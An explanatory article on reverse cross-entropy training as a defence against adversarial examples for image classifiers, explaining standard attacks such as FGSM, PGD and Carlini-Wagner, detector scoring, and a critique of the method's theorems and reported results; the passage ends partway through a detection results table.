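# Reverse cross-entropy training as a defence against adversarial examples, and how it fares under white-box attack

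## Adversarial examples, attackers and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a famous case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an image classifier recognised a panda in a photograph, then labelled the same photograph a gibbon after its pixel values were shifted by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

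Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) training is a defence against such inputs. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) proposed changing the loss function used to train an image classifier so that a separate detector can more easily tell manipulated images from normal ones. They reported better robustness against every kind of attacker they tried, including one who knows the detector. To judge that last claim, readers need to know how attackers find adversarial examples and how researchers score a defence.

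### Classifiers and small changes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one probability for each class. The neural networks in this literature do it in two stages. They first compute a score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits Z₁, …, Z_L of the L classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

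F_i = exp(Z_i) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z_L))

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the classifier predicts the first class. An attacker has to close the margin, which is the gap between the largest logit and the next largest, here 2. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy (CE) loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss here is 0.17 if the true class is the first and 2.17 if it is the second.

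Most of the experiments use two small datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

"Slightly" needs a measure. No formula captures exactly what a human eye notices, and researchers make do with simple distances between the original list of numbers and the changed one:

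- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The usual limit on perturbations to CIFAR-10 images is an L∞ distance of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 8/255 (about 0.031) on a 0–1 scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this limit.

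Pang and colleagues use a variant of L2 that they call distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 1 equals an L2 distance of about 0.22 on the 0–1 scale. An image within the L∞ limit of 8 cannot have a distortion above 8, but a small distortion does not guarantee a small L∞ distance, since changing one pixel value by 55 and leaving the other 3,071 unchanged gives a distortion of about 1. Results in the two measures are therefore hard to compare.

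Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why such small changes matter. If each of n pixel values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have an average size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixel values, while the limit on each change stays fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum moves by nearly 1, about half the margin in the example above. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so noisy photographs cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones.

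### How the attacks work

Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat them as roughly linear close to a given image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size ε in that direction for every pixel value at once:

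x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class and J the loss. A single step with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9%.

A single large step can overshoot because the gradient changes along the way. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced it with many small steps, a procedure they called the basic iterative method (BIM). After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and clips any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε. They also describe a variant, the iterative least-likely class method (ILCM), which pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, is BIM with a random starting point inside the permitted region. The attacker can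 restart it many times and keep the best result.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), also used in the RCE experiments, alters only a few pixels. At each step, it changes the pixel that moves the classifier most towards the wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a limit and doing as much damage as possible within it, their attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. It uses gradient descent to minimise

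‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second compares the logit of the target class with the largest of the other logits, and shrinks as the target's logit rises relative to that one. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary.

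The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed all the others. At κ = 0, the target class only has to be barely ahead. At κ = 10, its logit must lead by 10, which with ten classes means a probability above 99.9%. A detector that looks for low-confidence predictions will miss these high-confidence examples.

The attack works on logits because they change much more evenly than softmax probabilities, which are almost flat around a confidently classified image and then change very steeply. With probabilities, no single value of c suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss doing worst. Whether a defence looks strong can therefore depend on what the attack optimises.

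### What a failed attack proves

Researchers commonly report robustness in one of two ways. The first is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on the size of the change. The second is the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, which suits the C&W attack.

Robust accuracy and the smallest adversarial change are both estimated by a search, which can miss adversarial examples. True robust accuracy is the accuracy under the worst permitted change to each image, but an attack tries only some of the permitted changes, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. The smallest change found is also an upper bound, because a closer adversarial example may exist. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, and proofs are much harder to obtain.

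Mądry and colleagues' own results show the bound coming down. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, which gave it real resistance, and then attacked it within the limit of 8:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points, and 45.8% is only an upper bound on it. The drop can be much larger. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

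One common cause of such reversals is gradient masking, where misleading gradients make the attack fail, so the model looks robust even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. One useful warning sign it lists is an attack that fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could turn every image plain grey, so failure points to a fault in the attack.

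### Detectors and the people who attack them

A defence can aim to classify adversarial examples correctly, so that the altered panda is still labelled a panda, or to detect them and refuse to answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate families of defence and places RCE in the second. The RCE detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. The system returns the predicted class if the score is above the threshold and "NOT SURE" if it is below.

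Detection is a more modest aim than robust classification, because the system never recovers the right label for a rejected image and will also reject some normal images. Pang and colleagues have in mind uses such as semi-autonomous systems, where a warning can hand control to a human. Detection also makes the attacker's task harder, since the image must both get the wrong label and pass the detector. A network can do well on one aim and poorly on the other, so evidence of detection is not evidence of robust classification.

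How hard the double task is depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three cases, and Pang and colleagues adopt them:

- An oblivious attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- A black-box attacker knows what kind of detector is in place but not its parameters. The usual approach is to train a similar model, attack that, and hope that the results transfer.
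- A white-box attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.

The 2017 paper tests one detector in two of these cases. Metzen and colleagues had attached a second network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to recognise adversarial images. It caught 99% of those made with FGSM or JSMA. When an attacker who didn't know about the detector used the stronger C&W attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also rejected 28% of normal images. Their white-box attack defeated it completely. They treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and ran C&W on the combined system to find images that it would assign to neither that class nor the true one. The average L2 distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes remained invisible.

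An attack designed in this way for the defence under test is an adaptive attack, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider it the most important part of any evaluation. They draw on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, because a defender cannot count on the design staying secret. A defence that survives a white-box attacker will also survive one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. They call resistance to an oblivious attacker a "bare-minimum", and report regret that the 2017 paper did not make this explicit.

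### Scoring a detector

Any threshold trades one kind of error for another. The false-positive rate is the share of normal images that the detector rejects, and the true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects. Suppose a detector rejects images that score below a threshold, and it gives five normal images the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 and four adversarial images the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1. A threshold of 5.5 rejects all four adversarial images but also one of the five normal images, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 accepts every normal image but also half of the adversarial ones.

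The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random normal input above a random adversarial one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. In the example, the normal image scores higher in 18 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 90%.

A useful detector and a nearly useless one can have the same AUC. If 80% of adversarial images score below every normal image and the other 20% score like normal images, the AUC is 90%, and a threshold that rejects 1% of normal images catches about 80% of the attacks. If all adversarial images instead score like the lowest-scoring fifth of normal images, the AUC is again 90%, but the detector catches only 5% of the attacks at the same false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.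 An AUC also applies only to the adversarial images used to compute it, and a white-box attacker can keep adjusting each image until it passes the detector.

### The position in mid-2017

Detection had become popular because classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving so difficult. In a paper published in May 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them. Against a white-box attacker, five added no robustness and three added only a little. The most robust detector runs the network many times with parts of it switched off at random. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times as large, but they were still imperceptible.

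Some supposed signs of an adversarial image turned out to be artifacts of the dataset. One detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a normal digit are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

Pang and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed RCE in June 2017 and published it at NeurIPS the following year. They kept an existing detector, K-density, and changed how the network underneath it was trained. K-density estimates how close an input's last hidden vector (the network's internal description of the image just before the logits) lies to those of training images of the predicted class. It was one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner had evaded.

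## How reverse cross-entropy training works and what its theorems prove

K-density can separate manipulated images from normal ones only if their hidden vectors lie in different places, and ordinary training does little to ensure that. RCE training changes where the hidden vectors of normal images lie. Pang and colleagues arrived at it by considering the probabilities a classifier assigns to the classes it does not choose, which most users ignore.

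### The entropy of the other classes

The obvious signal for a detector is confidence, the probability of the predicted class. It is unreliable because an attacker can reach inputs far from anything in the training data, where the network extrapolates and may still give a wrong class a probability close to 1. Pang and colleagues therefore set the largest probability aside and measure how evenly the remaining probability is spread. They call the measure non-maximal entropy (non-ME):

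non-ME = −Σ_{i≠ŷ} F̂_i log F̂_i, where F̂_i = F_i / Σ_{j≠ŷ} F_j

Here ŷ is the predicted class, F_i is the probability of class i, and log is the natural logarithm. For a three-class output of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), dropping the 0.90 and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives (0.9, 0.1), which has an entropy of about 0.33. The output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gives (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, the highest value possible with three classes. With L classes the maximum is log(L−1), which is about 2.20 for ten classes.

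Both outputs have the same confidence. Conversely, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) also has a non-ME of 0.69, although the classifier is barely doing better than guessing. Non-ME does not measure confidence because the rescaling cancels the predicted class's logit, leaving a softmax over the other logits, which depends only on the gaps between them.

### The picture in hidden space

The logit of class i is a linear function of the last hidden vector h: Z_i = w_i · h + b_i, with weights w_i and constant b_i. The points where two classes have equal logits therefore form a flat surface in hidden space, or a line if that space has two dimensions. Part of this surface is the decision boundary between the two classes. The rest lies in the regions of other classes, where a third class has the highest logit. The set S_ŷ contains the points in the region of class ŷ where all the other classes have equal logits.

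By Lemma 1, non-ME within the region of class ŷ is constant along any set of points where the gaps between the other logits are fixed, and it reaches its maximum of log(L−1) only on S_ŷ.

Pang and colleagues illustrate the idea by drawing a two-dimensional hidden space with three classes. A normal input lies near the line where the two wrong classes tie. Without a detector, the attacker takes the shortest route to a decision boundary. If the detector rejects any input whose non-ME is below a threshold t, the attacker must go further, to where the boundary meets the region where non-ME is at least t.

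Made-up numbers show how much further. Let the three weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, with the first along the horizontal axis and all constants b_i equal to zero. A normal image of class 1 at (4, 0) has logits of 4, −2 and −2, a confidence of 99.5% and the maximum non-ME. An attacker who wants the label "class 2" has these options:

| Where the attacker crosses | Distance from (4, 0) | Non-ME | Confidence |
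|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the boundary | 3.46 | 0.19 | 49% |
| Nearest boundary point with a non-ME of 0.6 | 3.73 | 0.60 | 42% |
| Centre, where all three classes tie | 4.00 | 0.69 | 33% |

A threshold of 0.6 lengthens the route by 8%. Even the strictest possible threshold lengthens it by only 15%, because the centre always has the maximum non-ME. With ten classes arranged just as symmetrically, the strictest threshold lengthens it by 34%. Real networks need not be symmetrical, but the example suggests that a non-ME threshold alone makes the route only a fairly small amount longer.

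### Theorem 1: confidence at the boundary

Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who starts at a hidden vector h₀ in the region of class ŷ and moves to the decision boundary without changing the gaps between the other logits. By Lemma 1, non-ME stays constant along this path. The theorem compares the confidence at the boundary for different starting points.

At the boundary, class ŷ ties with its strongest rival, k. Dividing the softmax formula through by their common value gives

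F_ŷ = 1 / (2 + Σ exp(Z_i − Z_k))

where the sum runs over the other L−2 classes. None of these has a logit above that of k, so each term lies between 0 and 1. If k is far ahead of the rest, the sum is close to zero and the confidence is close to 1/2. If all the rivals tie, every term is 1 and the confidence is 1/L. Theorem 1 is this second case: the confidence on arrival is lowest, at exactly 1/L, for starting points on S_ŷ.

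The two earlier outputs show the difference. Starting from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the attacker must keep the 9:1 ratio between the rivals, so the output reaches the decision boundary at a ratio of 9:9:1, where confidence is 47%. Starting from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), it reaches the boundary at 1:1:1, where confidence is 33%.

Pang and colleagues conclude that, if the attacker cannot change non-ME, adversarial examples are hardest to make from inputs on S_ŷ. Training should therefore place normal images near this set by making their wrong-class probabilities as equal as possible.

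### The loss, and label smoothing taken past uniform

The RCE loss does this with an unusual target. For an image of class y, the reverse label R_y gives the true class 0 and every other class 1/(L−1). The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output:

RCE(x, y) = −Σ_i R_{y,i} log F_i(x) = −(1/(L−1)) Σ_{i≠y} log F_i(x)

It is smallest when the true class gets no probability and the wrong classes share all of it equally. (The name also refers to an unrelated loss for mislabelled training data, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, obtained by swapping label and prediction in the cross-entropy formula, and which later work such as *NLKI* (2025) still uses.)

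The target is an extreme form of label smoothing, a technique from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) that makes networks less confident. Label smoothing mixes the usual one-hot label, which gives the true class 1 and all others 0, with a uniform distribution. The true class gets 1 − ε + ε/L and each wrong class gets ε/L. The original work used ε = 0.1. Raising ε further, with ten classes, gives the following targets:

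| ε | True class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 (typical label smoothing) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10/9 (RCE) | 0 | 0.111 |

At ε = 1, the target is the same for every image, so the network can learn nothing about the classes. RCE corresponds to an ε slightly above 1, where the target again identifies the true class, but as the least likely one.

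Pang and colleagues reach the same target by adding a second term to the ordinary loss:

CE(x, y) + λ · RCE(x, y)

Minimising this sum pulls the output towards 1/(1+λ) for the true class and λ/((L−1)(1+λ)) for each of the others. With ten classes, λ = 9 gives the uniform target, and as λ goes to infinity the target approaches R_y. A NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper accordingly called the loss "not strictly new", but considered the analysis and its use for detection valuable.

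Moderate label smoothing also evens out the wrong classes, without going to the limit as reverse cross-entropy does. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) describes a similar geometry for this smoothing. It treats each class's weight vector as a template and the logit as a measure of how close the hidden vector is to that template. If the wrong-class logits are equal, the hidden vector is equally far from all the wrong templates. Ordinary cross-entropy lets those logits differ widely.

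Pang and colleagues object that smoothing biases the output, since a network that fits its smoothed targets perfectly still gives the true class a probability of only 91%. They want a method whose output approaches the one-hot label while the probabilities of the wrong classes become equal. The bias matters little for choosing a label, because the true class still has the highest probability. Their other argument, that RCE equalizes the wrong classes' probabilities faster, depends on Theorem 2.

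### Training a reversed classifier and negating its logits

Training first minimises the RCE loss by ordinary gradient descent, which produces a classifier that gives the true class the lowest probability. The second step, which needs no retraining, multiplies all the logits by −1 before the softmax, so the true class goes from having the lowest logit to having the highest.

Pang and colleagues use a cat from CIFAR-10 as the example on their conference poster. The ordinary label has a 1 for cat and a 0 for each of the other nine classes, while the reverse label has a 0 for cat and 1/9 for each of the others. Suppose the trained network gives cat a probability of 0.001 and each other class 0.111. Its logits could be −4.71 for cat and 0 for the rest. Negating them changes the cat logit to 4.71 and leaves the rest at 0, so the softmax returns 92.5% for cat and about 0.8% for each other class.

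Negating the logits changes the sign of every gap between them but not its size. Wrong classes with equal logits in the reversed network therefore still have equal logits afterwards, and non-ME stays close to its maximum.

This training evens out the wrong classes more than ordinary training does because differences between their probabilities produce larger gradients. For any cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the target for a wrong class is 0, so the gradient is just its probability. Once the network is confident, two wrong classes might have probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001. Both gradients are then tiny, and training does little to close the gap. In the reversed network, the wrong classes hold nearly all the probability. A wrong class with a probability of 0.10 and a target of 0.111 gets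 a gradient of −0.011, which is large enough to correct it.

The same formula implies that RCE starts training with a weaker gradient than cross-entropy. In an untrained network that assigns each of the L classes a probability of 1/L, the RCE gradient is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed and divided by L−1. This makes it 9 times weaker with ten classes and 999 times weaker with a thousand. Pang and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings for both losses, and accuracy on normal images stayed about the same. They add that ImageNet, a much larger dataset that commonly has a thousand classes, would need better tuning, and the weak gradient may be one reason.

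### Theorem 2: what negation preserves

Theorem 2 shows that the two steps produce a usable classifier. Let α be the largest error in any component of the reversed network's output on a training image, compared with the reverse label, and let α be much smaller than 1/L. After negation:

- Every probability is within α(L−1)² of the one-hot label.
- The probabilities of any two wrong classes differ by at most 2α²(L−1)².

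The proof takes only a few lines. Write g_i for exp(Z_i) in the reversed network. Negating a logit turns g_i into 1/g_i, so the new probability of the true class is

1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠y} g_y/g_i)

The true class gets at most α of the total, and each wrong class gets at least 1/(L−1) − α. Each ratio g_y/g_i is therefore at most about α(L−1), and summing the L−1 ratios gives the first bound. The second bound follows in the same way from the difference between 1/g_j and 1/g_k.

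For L = 10 and α = 0.001, the first bound is 0.001 × 81 = 0.081 and the second is 2 × 0.000001 × 81, or about 0.00016. The prediction in the cat example, with 92.5% confidence, is 0.075 from the one-hot label, so the first bound is nearly tight.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of classes grows. With a thousand classes, (L−1)² is almost a million. If a reversed network gives the true class a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally, its confidence after negation is only about 50%. Reaching 92.5% again would require a true-class probability of about 0.00000008.

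Pang and colleagues emphasise that the wrong-class differences shrink with α² under RCE but only with α under cross-entropy and label smoothing. For detection, this comparison is less favourable than it looks. Non-ME depends on the ratios between the wrong-class probabilities, and under RCE the probabilities themselves also shrink in proportion to α. Working out the ratios for ten classes and α = 0.001 gives:

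| Training target | Largest possible ratio between two wrong classes | Lowest non-ME (maximum 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No limit | Close to 0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1.22 | About 2.19 |
| RCE | 1.02 | About 2.20 |

RCE has a clear advantage over ordinary cross-entropy, which allows one wrong class to hold nearly all of the leftover probability. Its excess ratio is about one-eleventh of label smoothing's, but in both cases the excess shrinks in proportion to α. This comparison assumes that training reaches the same α with each target, which may not happen. Experiments are needed to show whether the difference matters in practice.

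### The K-density detector

The theorems are about non-ME, but Pang and colleagues recommend the K-density detector because it did better in most of their tests. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues introduced K-density in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They assumed that adversarial images lie away from the region normal images occupy, and measured this in the last hidden layer, where they expected the classes to form simpler shapes than in pixel space.

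For an input with hidden vector h and predicted class ŷ, the score is

KD(x) = (1/|X_ŷ|) Σ_{x_i ∈ X_ŷ} exp(−‖h_i − h‖²/σ²)

X_ŷ is the set of training images of the predicted class, and h_i is the hidden vector of training image x_i. Each training image contributes almost 1 if it is very close to the input and almost 0 if it is far away, and the score is the average of these contributions. The detector compares this score with its threshold T.

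The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. If it is too small, the score is high only right beside individual training images, and if it is too large, the score hardly varies from one place to another. Pang and colleagues set σ² to about 3.85 for networks trained with cross-entropy and 0.385 for those trained with RCE. For an input at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from three training images, the larger σ² gives a score of 0.69 and the smaller one 0.20. Scores from the two kinds of network are therefore not directly comparable, and each kind needs its own threshold.

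K-density can reject points between classes that non-ME accepts. In the three-class example, the centre has the highest possible non-ME, so the regions that a non-ME detector accepts for the three classes touch there, and an attacker can move from one to another without entering a rejected region. K-density would reject the centre if each class's training images cluster tightly around a point such as (4, 0).

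Pang and colleagues argue that an attacker can always find adversarial examples for any fixed classifier, because two nearly identical images on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different labels. A detector can address this by placing the rejection zone, labelled "NOT SURE", between the classes, so that no tiny step leads directly from one accepted label to another. The protection depends on how wide the zone is in pixel space.

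How tightly the training images cluster is therefore crucial, but no theorem covers it. The RCE loss makes the wrong classes' logits equal, which imposes L−2 conditions, or eight when there are ten classes. If the hidden layer has 64 dimensions, for example, the set S_ŷ still has 56, and the loss does not directly limit how far images spread out within it.

The evidence for tight clusters is a plot of the hidden vectors of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Pang and colleagues made it with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. They read the plot as showing that RCE places images near low-dimensional surfaces. The plot cannot show how wide the gaps between classes are, because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

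### Gaps between the theorems and security

The following objections are analysis. They come from the definitions and the geometry above, not from an attack on RCE.

The most serious problem is that Theorem 1 depends on a condition that nothing in the system enforces. The theorem holds, in the authors' words, "if we can somehow restrict adversaries" from changing non-ME on the way to the boundary. But an attacker with a copy of the network can try any number of intermediate images in private, and the detector scores only the one the attacker submits.

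Pang and colleagues relax the condition in their drawing, where the attacker may change non-ME as long as the final point stays above the threshold. Theorem 1 does not cover this attacker, so the claim that the route becomes longer rests on the drawing.

The target class also has its own high-density region, and the attack can end there. In the three-class example, normal images of class 2 cluster around (−2, 3.46). At that point the logits are −2, 4 and −2, so the confidence is 99.5% and non-ME is at its maximum. K-density is as high as for a normal image of class 2, because the score uses the training images of the predicted class. The straight route from (4, 0) crosses the boundary at the point nearest to the start, where non-ME is only 0.19. A detector would reject an image at that point, but this attacker continues past it to the class 2 cluster.

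Feinman and colleagues recognised this weakness. In a small experiment on MNIST, they followed several images through the steps of a BIM attack and saw the density for the original class fall while the density for the wrong class rose. They expected adversarial images to move towards the wrong class's region without entering it, and conceded that density estimation "may not work well" for images that come very near it. To address this, they added a second detector, the random switch-off method, which Carlini and Wagner later found to be the most robust of the ten detectors they tested.

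A detector can still make the attack harder. The cluster of class 2 is 6.93 from the starting point, twice the distance to the boundary, and the ratio is the same for ten symmetrically arranged classes. If RCE produces tighter clusters, the attacker has to move nearly the full distance to the cluster instead of stopping soon after the boundary. This is a plausible reason to expect some benefit from RCE under white-box attack, but the theorems do not prove that benefit.

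Theorem 1 also concerns confidence rather than distance to the boundary. An image at (0.4, 0) is ten times closer to the boundary than one at (4, 0), yet both have a confidence of one third when moved to the centre. Low confidence at the boundary does not by itself make the boundary hard to reach, and confidence rises again if the attacker continues into the target region.

With more than three classes, fixing the non-ME value also does not impose the condition that the theorem needs. The theorem fixes every gap between the other logits, but non-ME is a single number that determines all those gaps only at its maximum. With four classes, for example, the rescaled probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.77, 0.115, 0.115) have about the same non-ME but give confidences of 33% and 44% at the boundary.

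Theorem 2 is limited in a different way, because it applies to training images that the network already fits well. It does not guarantee a small α for a new image, whether or not an attacker designed it. The algebra uses only the network's output, so it also holds for adversarial images. If such an image brings the reversed output within a small α of the reverse label for "dog", Theorem 2 guarantees a confident "dog" with nearly equal probabilities for the other classes. This would help the attacker, because non-ME could not then distinguish the image from one of a real dog.

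Finally, the theorems measure distances in hidden space, while the attacker's limit applies to pixels. Pang and colleagues expect greater robustness in hidden space to carry over to the input, but do not prove it. A proof would need a limit on how far a small change in the pixels can move the hidden vector. If a change of size 1 could move it by at most K, then covering a distance of 6.93 would require a change of at least 6.93/K. RCE training sets no such limit, so K could be very large.

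In the linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues, with weights of average size 0.07, changes within the usual CIFAR-10 limit add up to about 6.7, nearly the whole distance between the two clusters. This shows that a wide gap in hidden space can correspond to an invisible change in the image, though it is not an estimate for RCE. A NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper asked for results on the "minimal detectable perturbation radius". The theorems don't give this radius, so evidence that RCE forces attackers to make larger changes has to come from testing it against attacks.

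## The authors' tests against attackers who ignore the detector

Most of Pang and colleagues' experiments on RCE assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but ignores the detector. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-32 and the deeper ResNet-56, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with CE and once with RCE. They kept all other settings the same for both losses, with 20,000 training steps on MNIST and 90,000 on CIFAR-10, batches of 128 images and one learning rate schedule. Any difference between a CE network and its RCE counterpart therefore comes from the loss or from chance.

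### Accuracy on normal images

With the detector switched off, Pang and colleagues report these error rates on the test images:

| Network | MNIST, CE | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.38% | 0.29% | 7.13% | 7.02% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.36% | 0.32% | 6.49% | 6.60% |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so the gap between 7.13% and 7.02% is 11 images. If two networks made errors independently at the same rate of 7%, a gap of about 36 images would be ordinary. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the gap is again 11 images, this time in favour of CE. The figures support the claim that RCE does not reduce accuracy on these datasets, but not the authors' further remark that RCE sometimes improves it.

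They also took the unchanged settings as a sign that RCE is easy to train. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), a paper on a different detector, partly supports this. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the only change for RCE was to drop gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step. On CIFAR-100, RCE training used half the learning rate and a different initialisation of the weights. RCE thus seems to need some tuning even with a hundred classes, far fewer than ImageNet's thousand.

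### Attacks on the classifier alone

Pang and colleagues then attacked ResNet-32, still without a detector. They plotted accuracy under FGSM, BIM, ILCM and JSMA against the size of the permitted change, and the RCE network was more accurate under all four attacks on both datasets.

The plots are weaker evidence than they look. Their horizontal axis runs from 0 to 0.2 on the 0–1 pixel scale, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit is about 0.031, so five-sixths of each CIFAR-10 plot covers larger changes than most researchers would allow. The attacks also seem to have been brief. On the CE network, FGSM took about 1.9 milliseconds per image and BIM about 3.3. One BIM step takes about as long as FGSM, so BIM can have run for only a few steps unless fixed overheads took up most of that time. Mądry and colleagues' results showed that using too few steps can overstate robustness. A change of loss can also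 make gradient steps less effective without moving the decision boundary.

The C&W attack is a much more thorough search. Pang and colleagues gave it nine rounds of binary search for the constant c, with up to 10,000 steps in each, and it took about 45 seconds per image on the CE networks. They also ran a high-confidence version, C&W-hc, with κ = 10. Their slides give the average smallest distortion that fooled each network:

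| Attack | CE | RCE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W on MNIST | 8.63 | 11.04 | 28% |
| C&W-hc on MNIST | 13.7 | 23.2 | 69% |
| C&W on CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 18% |
| C&W-hc on CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 1.81 | 95% |

RCE increases the distortion in every row, but on CIFAR-10 the distortion is tiny to begin with. A distortion of 0.77 means the typical pixel value changes by less than one level out of 255, which is too little to see. This is an L2 distance of about 0.17 on the 0–1 scale, up from 0.14 with CE. Without a detector, the RCE network remains almost as easy to fool as the CE network.

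The increase under C&W-hc is larger but harder to interpret, because κ is measured in logits and the two losses need not produce logits of the same size. Halving all of a network's logits would not change its labels or the smallest distortion that alters a label, but it would increase the distortion under C&W-hc, because a lead of 10 would then require what used to be a lead of 20. Part of the 95% may therefore reflect the scale of the logits. An attacker who only wants the network to be as confident as it is on normal images could also choose a smaller κ, since the network was more confident on nearly all the C&W-hc images than on the normal ones.

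In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues say these results show that RCE increases a model's robustness "in general". That claim is too broad to rest on an 18% increase in an invisible change.

### Confidence, non-ME and K-density as detection scores

The case for RCE rests more on detection. Pang and colleagues computed the AUC of three scores on ResNet-32: the confidence of the prediction, non-ME and K-density. They used only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. These are their results on CIFAR-10 for five of the six attacks, in per cent, with the CE network's figure before the arrow and the RCE network's after it:

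| Attack | Confidence | Non-ME | K-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5 → 92.6 | 66.9 → 91.4 | 99.7 → 98.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 → 0.7 | 64.6 → 70.2 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| JSMA | 99.2 → 99.5 | 27.3 → 91.9 | 85.8 → 95.4 |
| C&W | 99.5 → 99.6 | 50.2 → 94.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| C&W-hc | 0.0 → 0.2 | 28.8 → 53.6 | 75.4 → 91.8 |

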